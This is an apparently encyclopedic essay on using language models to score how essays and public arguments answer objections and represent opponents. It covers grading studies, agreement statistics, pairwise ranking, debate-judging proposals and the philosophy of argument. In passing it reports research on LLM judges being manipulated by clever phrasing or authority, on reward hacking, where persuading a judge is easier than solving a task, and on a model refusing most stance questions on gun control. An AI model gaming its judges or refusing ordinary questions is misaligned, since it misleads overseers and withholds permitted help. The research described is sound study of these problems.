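# Using language models to score how essays answer objections and represent opponents

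## How a language model grades an essay

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to mark written work. In most current research the software is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model receives an essay and written criteria, and returns a score, usually with reasons. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Researchers have mostly tried LLM judges on school and university essays, because those come with teachers' marks to compare against. An LLM judge can also score a newspaper column or a blog post, and it can score a single quality, such as how well the writer raises and answers objections, instead of the writing as a whole.

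In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) had a model rate an American school pupil's essay about online schooling. The model used one line of a rubric, "Effectively addresses counterarguments". A rubric is the written set of criteria and score levels that a rater works from. The model gave the essay the highest of five levels, "Exemplifying". Its justification was that the essay names specific opposing views and develops responses to them, for instance by refuting the claim that online schooling eliminates bullying. The human label was the same.

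A second version of the model scored the essay one level lower. Both justifications open with the same words, that the essay "acknowledges specific opposing viewpoints and develops responses to them". The explanations suggest that the two versions identified the same content in the essay but rated it differently.

Kumar and colleagues chose this essay to illustrate a success. The grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which they had trained further on other essays and other rubric lines. Across all six lines of the rubric, the version that got the online-schooling essay right exactly matched the human label 43.6% of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, a 2025 model, did so 53.2% of the time with no extra training.

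The essays and levels come from an earlier project, *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, in which Peczuh, Kumar and colleagues had graduate students rate 500 argumentative essays from grades 6 to 12. For counterargument, 231 essays got the bottom level, which means they contained no counterargument. Another 113 got the next level, for vague mentions such as "others may disagree", and only 17 got the top level. Grading the same 500 essays with GPT-5, with a few worked examples in each prompt, cost the researchers about $40, or eight cents an essay.

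### The prompt and the rubric

An LLM writes its output one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. To get a grade, the user writes the input so that a sensible grade is likely to come next. The prompt that Kumar and colleagues used for GPT-5 begins by assigning a role ("You are a calibrated educational scorer"). It then defines the five levels in general terms, names and defines the one skill to rate, describes each level for that skill, and supplies the essay. Finally, it tells the model to write one line with the label, then one with the justification, and nothing else.

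In that format the score comes first, so the justification cannot have influenced it unless the model does hidden reasoning beforehand, as GPT-5 does. The prompt in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) puts detailed reasoning before the number. Whether this helps seems to depend on what the model was trained on. On rubric lines that were new to Llama, Kumar and colleagues found that training it to justify first raised exact matches from 36.2% to 39.9%. On lines it had already seen, Peczuh and colleagues found a small drop, from 60.4% to 57.3%.

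The reasons Llama gives for its scores may not describe how it reached them. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the justifications in Llama's training data. It was given each essay with the human label and told to defend that label without questioning it. Training on such text makes a model good at writing plausible defences of scores.

How much the wording of the rubric matters also depends on training. When Kumar and colleagues removed the descriptions of the levels and left only the name and definition of an unfamiliar skill, exact matches fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, and agreement beyond chance fell to almost nothing. When Peczuh and colleagues removed the descriptions for familiar skills, the results hardly changed. A new rubric line for public argument, with no marked examples to train on, is like the unfamiliar skill, so how well the model scores it depends almost entirely on the wording.

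The wording of instructions can also introduce a proxy, something countable that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026), master's students in Sweden wrote replies to AI-generated arguments, and then the students, a teacher and six LLMs scored the replies. For one of the six criteria, sufficient content, the models' instructions included "minimum of 300 words", but the instructions for the students' peer reviews did not. *MAGIC* (2025), a system for grading essays from the GRE (an American graduate admissions test), includes the line "The length of the essay matters" in its prompt for argumentative quality. If scores from either system rise with length, the instructions are part of the reason.

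Learning Commons' *Critical Thinking*, a tool for essays in grades 8 to 10, was first released on September 3, 2026 and runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It rates an essay on five criteria, including counterarguments, and for each it gives a level, its reasoning, and verbatim quotes that a teacher can check against the essay. The overall score is the median of the five ratings. An essay with no counterargument can therefore get the lowest rating on that criterion and still get the second-highest overall score, if its other four ratings are at that level. Readers who want to know how an essay handles objections need to check the counterargument rating as well as the overall score.

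### Repeated runs and several models

LLMs choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can return a different score each time it is run. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies of LLM scoring. Nine reported consistent scores across repeated runs, and six reported substantial variation. Eight studies set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Others ran the prompt several times and took the average or the most common answer.

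Scoring an essay repeatedly with the same model and averaging the scores reduces sampling noise but not the model's own bias. Averaging across different models can also reduce the bias they don't share. If five models made independent errors, their average would have a fifth of the error variance of one model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have 60% of that variance, and adding more models could not bring it below 50%. Some correlation is likely, since models are trained on much the same text and often on one another's output.

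### Comparing essays in pairs

The methods described so far use pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates one text on its own. Pointwise scores tend to cluster together. Thirteen studies in the review by Favero and colleagues found that models avoided the ends of the scale, which makes it hard to tell good essays from very good ones. Pairwise scoring avoids this problem by showing the judge two texts and asking which is better.

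In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) took 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics and paired them within each topic. Each prompt presented Argument A and Argument B, named one aspect of quality, and allowed the answers "A", "B" or "Tie". Twelve open-weight models judged the pairs three times each. The study used each model's majority answer and counted a three-way split as a tie. Labels differed between runs in at most 7.75% of cases.

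To turn such verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every text a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A text with twice the strength of its opponent should win two comparisons in three. Here is an invented case with three essays and 15 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Verdicts | Probability from strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
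|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 10, B wins 5 | A wins: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3 |
| B and C | B wins 10, C wins 5 | B wins: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3 |
| A and C | A wins 12, C wins 3 | A wins: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5 |

A computer fits the model by finding strengths at which each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C do this exactly (22, 15 and 8 wins). Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Ocampo and colleagues entered each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side.

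The Bradley-Terry model can also predict the results of comparisons nobody made. If nobody had compared A with C, the first two rows alone would give the same strengths and predict that A beats C four times in five. A judge therefore needs to see only a sample of the pairs, which helps because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of essays, and a thousand essays make 499,500 pairs. The model assumes, however, that essays can be ranked on a single scale of quality. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, it gives all three essays the same score. Scores are also relative, so a column can come first in a set where every column ignores the other side.

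### Checking the grader against people

The usual test of an LLM judge is to compare its scores with human scores for the same texts. The simplest measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the essays that people rate highly also get high scores from the model. Correlation does not account for the overall level of the marks, so a model that scores every essay exactly one level below the teacher has a perfect correlation with the teacher even though none of their scores match.

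Kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves, after allowing for luck. Two raters who give most essays a 3 will often agree even without reading them, so kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck they achieved. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than luck. On a scale with several levels, researchers usually prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements. It takes the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same essay, divides it by the average squared gap they would have if their scores were shuffled among the essays, and subtracts the result from 1. A gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of four levels counts as 16. Of the 24 studies in the Favero review that reported quadratic weighted kappa, 14 had values above 0.60, conventionally labeled "substantial" agreement or better, and ten had lower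 values.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every text falls in the same category. For example, two raters might each decide whether 100 columns mention any objection. Both answer yes for 90 columns and disagree on the other ten, with each rater answering yes for five of them. They agree 90% of the time, but because each says yes to 95 columns, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that estimates chance agreement in a way that a lopsided category does not inflate. In this example his estimate is 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.89.

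AC1 reflects how seldom the raters differ, while kappa reflects that they never agreed on a column that lacks an objection, so there is no evidence that they can identify such columns. Reporting only AC1, or its version for ordered scales, AC2, may therefore suggest better agreement than kappa would. Adewumi and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.33 for five of their six models and interpret it as general alignment with human assessment. That interpretation is generous for such a low value, and it rests on 35 texts.

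### What human disagreement does to the numbers

People disagree about arguments for reasons that more training only partly removes. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) give two of these reasons in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*: there are many notions of quality, and people perceive each of them subjectively. Their example is someone who defends Mark Twain's use of a racial slur by saying that *Huckleberry Finn* captured everyday Midwestern speech. The point is plainly relevant, but whether it is effective depends a good deal on the reader.

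The graduate students who rated the 500 school essays had a detailed rubric, a 90-minute training session and a meeting to resolve disagreements. Their agreement on the rubric's counterargument line was then 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Peczuh and colleagues had set 0.6 as the minimum acceptable value, lower than the usual 0.8.

No grader can agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other. The standard correction for this, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is

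corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human ratings).

Reliability here is the expected correlation between two sets of human ratings of the same essays. If reliability is 0.70 and a model's scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60 divided by √0.70 (about 0.84), or about 0.72. This estimates how well the model's scores would correlate with the average of a very large panel of similar raters. By the same formula, a model that reproduced the panel's average exactly would correlate with one rater's marks at about 0.84, which is the ceiling.

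The ceiling is higher than the 0.70 agreement between two people, so a model can agree with teachers better than teachers agree with each other and still have room to improve. The same holds for pairwise verdicts. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two people agree about 85% of the time on which of two pieces of children's creative writing is better, and that their AI judges agree with people 82 to 83% of the time. (The figures come from No More Marking, the company they run, which offers this kind of assessment.) If each person picks the better piece with the same probability and errs independently, 85% agreement implies that each is right about 92% of the time, so a flawless judge would agree with either of them about 92% of the time. The AI judges are close to the human agreement rate but further below the rate a flawless judge would reach.

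The correction assumes that human disagreement is random noise, unrelated to the model's errors. If the teachers and the model both favor long essays, that shared bias raises the observed correlation, and dividing by a number below 1 raises it further. The correction also requires someone to have measured the reliability. In the data that Ocampo and colleagues used, a single crowd worker had judged each pair. Their best model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.47, and there is no way to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from the crowd workers.

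### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will give a pupil the same score, but that score is very weak evidence of how well the pupil writes. A grader that only measured an essay's length would be a more extreme case, since its scores would be perfectly repeatable but have little to do with the essay's quality.

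*ExecRubrics* (2026) proposes writing rubrics as executable programs. One function in its code looks for responses to objections using a list of rebuttal markers that includes "however", "despite", "still" and "but". If it finds enough of them, it reports that the argument contains some rebuttal or balancing language. The function always returns the same result for the same text, but a marker can appear without a rebuttal, as in "The train was late but comfortable". A writer can also refute an opponent's best point in plain declarative sentences without using any of the words on the list.

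Much of the appeal of an LLM judge is that it doesn't rely on a word list. But consistent scores are only weak evidence that the judge is valid. Ocampo and colleagues found that their smaller models gave more stable answers than the larger ones but were less accurate. High agreement with human raters is better evidence, though it shows validity only to the extent that the humans were rating the quality in question and not, say, fluency or length.

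### From counting commas to writing prompts

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, started Project Essay Grade in 1966 to mark essays by computer. Page reasoned that a computer could not observe the qualities teachers care about but could count things that tend to go with them, such as words, commas and uncommon words. He called these counts "proxes". The program weighted them so that their sum came as close as possible to marks from human teachers, then applied the same weights to new essays. Later systems added finer measures of grammar, vocabulary and organisation. E-rater, from the Educational Testing Service, began scoring essays for the GMAT business school test in 1999. Peczuh and colleagues describe these early approaches as relying on surface features: word counts, lexical diversity and syntactic patterns.

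In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks, which learn their own features from marked essays. Many trained them on a public collection of essays from a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize. These scorers can only reproduce the kind of mark they were trained on, so people must mark more essays for each new rubric. Prompted LLMs can score essays on a new criterion within hours, without that extra marking. The review by Favero and colleagues, which covers January 2022 to October 2025, includes four studies from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 22 from 2025. Forty of the 46 used some version of OpenAI's GPT, and 14 still tested their models on the 2012 collection or a variant of it.

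Researchers can ask a language model to score any quality of an essay, but this has not yet much changed which qualities they ask for. Favero and colleagues remark in their introduction that essay-scoring systems rarely model counterargument handling explicitly, and their tally of what the studies scored is consistent with this. The 29 datasets behind the 46 studies define 82 differently named traits. On average, 86% of a dataset's traits concern rhetorical effectiveness, mostly correct language and clear organisation. Only 25% concern what argumentation theorists call dialectical reasonableness, which includes answering objections, and 5% concern the logic of individual arguments. (A trait can count under more than one heading.) Even the 25% probably overstates the attention to objections, because the category also includes whether an essay is relevant to the question set. Traits for how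 a writer engages with other people's positions, such as interactivity and civility, are almost entirely missing. So when one of these studies reports that a model agrees with teachers about argumentative essays, they agree mostly about how the essays are written.

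## Proposals to score public argument

Several writers and organizations have proposed using LLMs to judge public arguments, such as columns, blog posts and policy debates. Some want the LLM to decide which side is right, some want it to flag misleading sentences or record an author's past accuracy, and a few want it to assess whether a text treats opposing views fairly.

### Hanson's judged debates

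The economist Robin Hanson sketched a debate format with a language model as judge in *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post is undated but probably appeared around the middle of 2026, because a reader commenting on it described the blogger Curtis Yarvin's essay "Redpilling Claude" as being from "several months ago", and darthcoder (2026) dates that essay to January 13, 2026, in *In Defense of Mencius Moldbug*.

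Hanson complains that experts in many policy areas know details that conflict with conventional wisdom, but people usually accuse them of political bias when they point this out. LLMs also tend to give the conventional answer to a simple policy question. Hanson thinks they contain most of the conflicting details too, but do not identify the conflict until someone points it out, as the debate is meant to do.

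Two people agree to debate a policy claim and pick a model as judge. The texts come in two kinds. A "position" is a summary of under about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. An "analysis" runs to about 2,000 words at most and cites expert sources or results. The draft procedure goes like this:

1. Both debaters and the model write and share their initial positions.
2. Each debater submits an analysis by a deadline, for example one day. The model replies with its own analysis of the two and a new position.
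3. Each debater submits a response and a position. The model again replies with an analysis and a new position.
4. Each debater submits a last analysis and position. The model gives its final analysis and its verdict.

The model states a position four times, so if it gives numbers, onlookers can see when its position changed. In an invented example, it might start at 60 on the claim that a city should cap rents, drop to 45 after being given studies of new construction, and finish at 40. The verdict is about the claim, so ignoring a strong objection hurts a debater only if the model's position shifts as a result. Hanson thinks three cycles are enough because debaters can point the model to standard expert results. He also suggests training the model beforehand on a framework that everyone accepts, such as economic efficiency, so that debaters don't have to argue about it every time.

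These proposals depend on models changing their position when shown arguments, which they mostly do. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 disputed issues, with and without human-written arguments in the prompt, and found the models open to persuasion on most issues. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, however, the model started with a strong view, taking the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any argument. Every model given the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its position.

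Hanson wants the verdict to depend on the logical relation between expert knowledge and the claim. The *MillStone* result does not show that a model's verdict would. Triedman and Shmatikov report that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, and they describe their open-mindedness score as a measure of susceptibility to manipulation. A model could get the same score whether it was swayed by good arguments or by impressive names. Refusals were also a practical problem for Hanson's first step. When asked for its stance on gun control with no arguments supplied, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, refused 83.3% of the time. Refusals became much rarer once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

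One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that LLMs are too easy to manipulate, so the debates would become "a game of magic phrases" of little interest to human spectators. Another cited Yarvin's essay as a case of someone changing a model's position with a particular series of prompts. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides good evidence that LLMs are easy to manipulate, noting that convincing an LLM judge is often easier than solving the task correctly. But it also supports Hanson's format, because training two AIs to argue against each other before the judge, which gives each a reason to expose the other's tricks, reduced the problem.

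In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with "consultancy", where a single AI advises the judge unopposed. Debate did better only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. These two projects used mathematics, code and logic, where the researchers could check the answers. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used more political claims, about COVID-19 and climate change. Their ordinary AI judges were right 69.8% of the time and their human judges 70.1%. Those claims still had right answers, but a claim such as "the city should cap rents" may not. If it doesn't, researchers can't use an answer key to detect when a debater has won through clever phrasing.

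A different commenter asked where Hanson got the idea that LLMs are "much less likely to be accused of political bias". According to this commenter, all sides accuse them routinely, and nobody can refute the charge because nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. The accusations are certainly common. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and Triedman and Shmatikov describe several earlier studies as finding a center-left lean. (Those studies used political quizzes, which have biases of their own, as Rozado points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*.)

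Hanson, however, claims only that people accuse models of bias less than they accuse experts. That could be true even if they accuse models a lot, and nobody in the thread compares the two. It could also stop being true, as Hanson's "at least for now" allows. Models have so far mostly repeated conventional wisdom. If a model's verdicts start to contradict it, people who dislike them will have the same reason to call the model biased that they have with experts.

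A third prediction in the comments was that whoever goes last will have a major advantage, since LLMs seem quick to agree with the last thing said. Hanson gives both debaters the same deadline but does not say whether they can see each other's texts before then. Even if they can't, one text has to come second in the prompt. Running the judge twice with the order swapped would show whether order decided the result. Hanson does not report a trial of his proposal. When a reader suggested two possible opponents, he replied that one doesn't do policy debate and the other "agrees with me too much".

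An early prototype called DebateGrader scores the debaters instead of the claim. A user submits a thread or transcript, and models extract each side's premises, conclusion and unstated assumptions. The software picks a rubric from a library and publishes it before the verdict, so that observers can dispute the standard as well as the result. It scores each speaker separately, "blind to the other". This prevents a strong speaker from making the other look worse by contrast. But it is an odd choice for judging how people handle objections, because a judge that sees only one speaker can check whether that speaker answers an objection, but not whether the opponent raised that objection.

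Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a looser proposal in *AI Referees Can Help* (2026). Tang wants public AI referees to get people in online debates to ask what is happening instead of which side everyone is on.

### Forethought's design sketches

The research organization Forethought has proposed tools that would check public writing as people read it. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) cover five technologies. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) announced them on February 6 in *Some tools for collective epistemics*. Rhetoric highlighting and reliability tracking are the most directly relevant to authors.

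Rhetoric highlighting would underline sentences that persuade by misleading. The software would first break a text into its explicit and implied claims and fetch the relevant passages from any works it cites. Classifiers would check for techniques such as insinuation, selective quotation, hidden assumptions and misuse of statistics. A last stage would rate how serious each problem is and select which ones to show. Readers would see colored highlights with one-line explanations, and writers could run the same checks on a draft.

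Forethought estimates the cost of checking everything a person reads, assuming 30 pages an hour and 20 sentences a page. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), come to 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. That is too much for most people, but a publisher could check a column once for all its readers. By the same arithmetic, an 80-sentence column needs 400,000 tokens, or about 13 cents at the cheapest rate.

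Highlighting works better when a writer misquotes an opponent than when a writer leaves out the strongest objection, because an omission leaves no sentence to underline. Forethought's list of moves to catch includes several ways of misrepresenting people, but it does not include leaving out what they would say.

Reliability tracking would rate people instead of texts. The software would collect a public figure's past statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check whether the claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true, and whether the person kept the promises within a reasonable time. Users would see a separate rating for each type and could see how the software reached it. Forethought estimates the cost at between cents and hundreds of dollars per person.

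For vague claims, Forethought's sketch suggests averaging over the plausible readings. On controversial subjects, users could name the sources they trust. People might protect their ratings by saying only boring things or by deleting old posts, so the tracker should also record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old posts. Forethought also notes that anyone with a bad rating has a motive to attack the tool, set up a rival one or sue. A tracker for whether columnists give the other side a fair hearing would depend much more on the judge, because later events can't settle that question as they can settle a prediction.

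Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people write. It describes two stable situations. In a low-honesty society, people lie often and nobody is surprised, so liars face few consequences. In a high-honesty society, most statements are true, so a false one stands out and someone will find it worth investigating. Making claims easier to check could help move a society from the first to the second.

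As a rough illustration, suppose a misleading claim gains a writer 10 units of influence, and a flag that readers notice loses the writer 50. If readers notice flags on 10% of misleading claims, the expected loss is 5, so writers still gain by misleading. At 30%, the expected loss is 15, and honesty is the better choice. But if readers also notice flags on 15% of honest claims, honest writers lose 7.5 on average. Misleading writers then lose only 7.5 more than honest ones, which is less than the 10 they gain, so misleading is again the better choice. The checker therefore has to distinguish honest claims from misleading ones, not just catch many misleading ones, and readers have to see the flags and care about them.

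In the first reply to the February announcement, mako yass wrote that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted, and that people can build this kind of annotation tool but it won't reach readers. Ad blockers, the big exception, have reached about 30% of internet users by the commenter's figure. Forethought accepts that most people won't seek such tools out, and suggests building them into platforms or giving them to experts first. Until something like that happens, the flags will put little pressure on a writer with a large audience.

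### Scoring fairness to opponents

Most proposals to score steelmanning itself concern text written by AI. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should check whether a model consistently steelmans each position on a contested issue. Anthropic already does something similar. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the company has trained Claude towards passing an "ideological Turing test", which means describing political views accurately enough that people who hold them would agree with the description. In its evaluation, Anthropic requests opposite arguments on the same topic, for instance that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and that it weakens it, and compares the answers.

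Anthropic's evaluation of political bias in Claude uses models as graders, and they give a separate grade for opposing perspectives. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 may have weighted the same grading instructions differently. Claude seemed to put more emphasis on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. A publication that scored columns for fairness would face the same problem, since a different grader could apply a different standard of fairness.

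The economist Bryan Caplan originally proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 as a test for people. Brand (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, treats it as a way to measure how well someone understands an opponent's reasons. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned it into a game for 203 participants and found that arguing the opposite side reduced hostility over the issue. Neither use needs a machine judge. The closest thing to a machine-judged version is Anthropic's, which tests Claude.

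A language model that scores essays would have to predict what the writer's opponents would say. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives some reason to doubt that models can do this. It reports that LLM judges agree only weakly with people when they rate summaries of public opinion on qualities that include how well a summary represents the rater's view. A smaller model trained on judgments from 4,500 participants did better, so the ability may be learnable, but a prompted general-purpose model doesn't necessarily have it.

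One can also ask the opponents directly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes surveying people on each side about whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choosing the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. An answer that 90% of one side and 40% of the other call fair would lose to one that 60% of each side call fair. Surveying readers about every blog post would be too expensive, but surveys on a sample of posts could show whether a model's fairness scores match the judgments of the people being represented.

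### Four uses of a score

The same score can be used to give a writer private feedback, rank what readers see, rate authors in public, or settle a dispute. A model could judge essays well enough for one of these uses but far too poorly for another. RoastMyPost, LA Times Insights and Objection AI are early tools that apply models to published writing or to disputes about it.

Private feedback is the least demanding use of a model judge. A bad comment wastes only a minute or two of the writer's time, and whether the draft deserves a 3 or a 4 hardly matters. But the judge must find some objections the writer missed, and it must not flatter. In Sinica Podcast's *Through Enemy Eyes*, a writer describes using AI to stress-test positions in essays and speeches, but not to write them. A simple setup may be enough. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and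 Irsova (2026) asked the researchers behind 44 meta-analyses to rank three AI reports on their own paper by usefulness. Two of the reports came from tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win, in which several AI agents debate. They conclude that debate probably does not improve on a single pass by a leading model. The researchers ranked the reports only against each other, so the study doesn't show how useful the best one was.

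Scores used for ranking can be too high or too low as long as they put essays in about the right order, especially near the cutoff for what readers see. Systematic errors, such as marking down a topic or style, are more serious because readers don't see the affected essays and so can't complain. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear proposes having models rank blog essays but says this must not be the only way for writing to reach the public.

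Public scores for authors need to be accurate in absolute terms and mean the same thing across topics and over time. Averaging over many texts reduces random error but doesn't remove consistent bias. Suppose a judge's scores for single columns have a random error of one level on a five-level scale. The average over 25 columns then has a random error of a fifth of a level, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of columns. But if the judge also scores every column from one political side half a level too low, the average for an author on that side will still be half a level too low. Forethought suggests "flip tests" for AI systems, which swap the ideology or organization attached to a position and change nothing else. A judge that rates authors should pass such a test before anyone publishes its ratings. Its ratings also need to stay accurate once authors start writing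 to score well. This is a problem of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people aim at it.

Verdicts on disputes demand the most of the judge, because it has to be right about the subject as well as the writing. It must be able to rule against its own starting view and give the same ruling whichever side it reads first. The choice of model also matters. In *MillStone*, Claude Opus 4 was evenly split on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, while all the other models consistently called him effective. Hanson's format partly deals with this by requiring both debaters to accept the judge beforehand, but a columnist who gets a verdict without asking for one hasn't agreed to the judge.

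### The case for scoring

The simplest argument for using models is that they cost little. Peczuh and colleagues paid eight cents each to have school essays graded, and at that price a model could score a thousand essays for $80. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. A model could also score essays that few people read. Much public writing is now assessed only by its popularity, which depends heavily on who already has an audience. As philosophybear says, an essay by someone with 37 subscribers is unlikely to find readers however good it is.

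The second argument is that models treat cases uniformly. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, comments on the argument, from an article about AI in the justice system, that things like the time of day don't affect an AI's judgments. Downes thinks this applies to evaluation of any kind, and that people are far more biased than current models. He still feels that something is wrong with being judged by a machine, and suggests that human judges sense differences between cases that they cannot name. They may, but an editor may also be responding to the prestige of the writer's university. A model can easily be rerun on the same essay with the writer's name changed, which is hard to do with an editor.

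AI's effect on writing provides another argument for scoring. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* accepts that good prose no longer shows good thinking, now that a chatbot can make a cogent-sounding case for nearly anything. It says that public debate mainly serves a silent audience, and that a case should survive only if it withstands the strongest available reply. Readers could then use help checking whether a fluent column has met that reply. A commenter on the article worries that smooth AI prose makes flaws harder to spot. If so, readers have more reason to want help, but the scoring model also needs to be checked, because the same prose could mislead it.

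### The case against

Readers may trust a score more than they should. "Counterarguments: 2 out of 5" looks like a measurement, and few readers will ask how closely the judge's scores match people's or whose idea of a good answer it applies. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, warns that LLM judges have hidden and unpredictable biases that common prompting techniques do not remove. Readers can challenge a score when a tool publishes its rubric and reasons, as DebateGrader does, but most will not do so.

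The law professor Wendy Tam argues that when millions of voters get political information from a handful of models, those models can influence the judgment that a democracy reaches collectively (summarized in Legal Theory Blog, *Tam on Language Models as Political Intermediaries*, 2026). Tam is writing about answers to voters' questions, but scores that decide which columns people read could have a similar effect. To tell good influence from bad, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effect of LLMs on people's views with that of deliberative polling, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinion. Researchers could test scores in the same way, by checking whether readers who see them change their minds as deliberating citizens do.

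Writers may also all end up writing to suit the same model. Human editors are biased, but in different directions. If ten editors each independently have a 20% chance of accepting an unusual essay, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 89%. If all ten rely on the same model, and the essay has a 20% chance of scoring well, its chance of being accepted anywhere stays at 20%.

The model's taste may also affect which objections it counts. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which contends that LLMs flatten long-form public debate, gives examples of main arguments that people made and models missed. The paper studies models as writers, but a model judging whether a columnist answered the main objections also needs some idea of what they are. If it relies on the ones a model would think of, a columnist who answers a less familiar objection may get no credit.

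Offering readers a choice of several judges would help where the judges differ, but sometimes they don't. When Triedman and Shmatikov asked models whether AI is beneficial for society, every response from every model was yes.

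## What can be measured about objections and opponents

Anyone scoring how well a text handles objections first has to decide what handling them well means. Philosophers of argument disagreed about this long before language models existed, and some doubt that a writer has to answer objections at all.

### The duty to answer objections

Logic courses traditionally teach that an argument consists of premises and a conclusion. The philosopher Ralph Johnson thinks this leaves out an essential part. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he calls the premises and conclusion the "illative core" and adds a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer anticipates objections and deals with rival positions. He argues that people give reasons to rationally persuade others who disagree, and that they must deal with what the other side will say for the same purpose.

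Johnson's example is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. He then raises the objection that governments act on their own judgment in everything else, and that censorship assumes no more than that. Mill answers that acting on an opinion while critics are free to attack it is very different from forbidding them to attack it.

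The philosopher Trudy Govier explains in *Arguing Forever?* (1997) that an argument's conclusion can be false even when its premises are acceptable and give good grounds for it. There may be an equally good argument on the other side, and someone who reads only the first argument has no way to tell whether there is one.

But Govier also worries that the duty to answer objections never ends. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs replies to objections, the reply needs them too, and so on. New objections also keep arriving. Govier writes that someone who completes a case on November 30, 1997, may face a new objection the next day.

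Johnson answers that only the model case of an argument needs a dialectical tier, though he concedes in a note that model cases still face the regress. He adds that premises raise the same difficulty, since each could need further support, yet arguers manage to stop somewhere. Scott Aikin defends the tier on the grounds that an argument justifies belief in its conclusion only if it deals with whatever would defeat that justification. One can also deny that a writer has a duty to answer objections, because other people in a debate can raise and answer them, and a writer who had to do all of it alone might never publish. That is reasonable for a debate as a whole, but many readers see only one column from it.

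Govier's own solution is the most useful for scoring. An "Exhaustive Case" answers every objection and rival position that anyone has raised. A "Good Case" answers only the significant objections and rival positions, but it must fairly represent every objection it takes up. An objection can be significant because it would ruin the argument if correct, or because the audience takes it seriously, so writers should answer even an objection they find silly if their readers find it important. Govier doesn't claim to have settled how to choose which objections to answer.

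According to Johnson, Mill could have failed by misstating the objection, answering it poorly, or leaving out another he should have dealt with. Johnson's criteria are therefore accuracy, adequacy and appropriateness. He thinks the usual standards for arguments can settle whether an answer is adequate, but calls the choice of objections "uncharted territory".

### Stating the other side fairly

The best-known rules for describing an opponent come from the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, as presented by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the version The Marginalian (2014) quotes from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*, a critic should first restate the target's position so "clearly, vividly, and fairly" that the target wishes they had put it that way. The critic should then list points of agreement and anything learned from the target before criticizing. In *Follow Rapoport's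 Rules*, Dennett admits that critics can't always restate a position well enough to make the target wish this, but says it is the goal.

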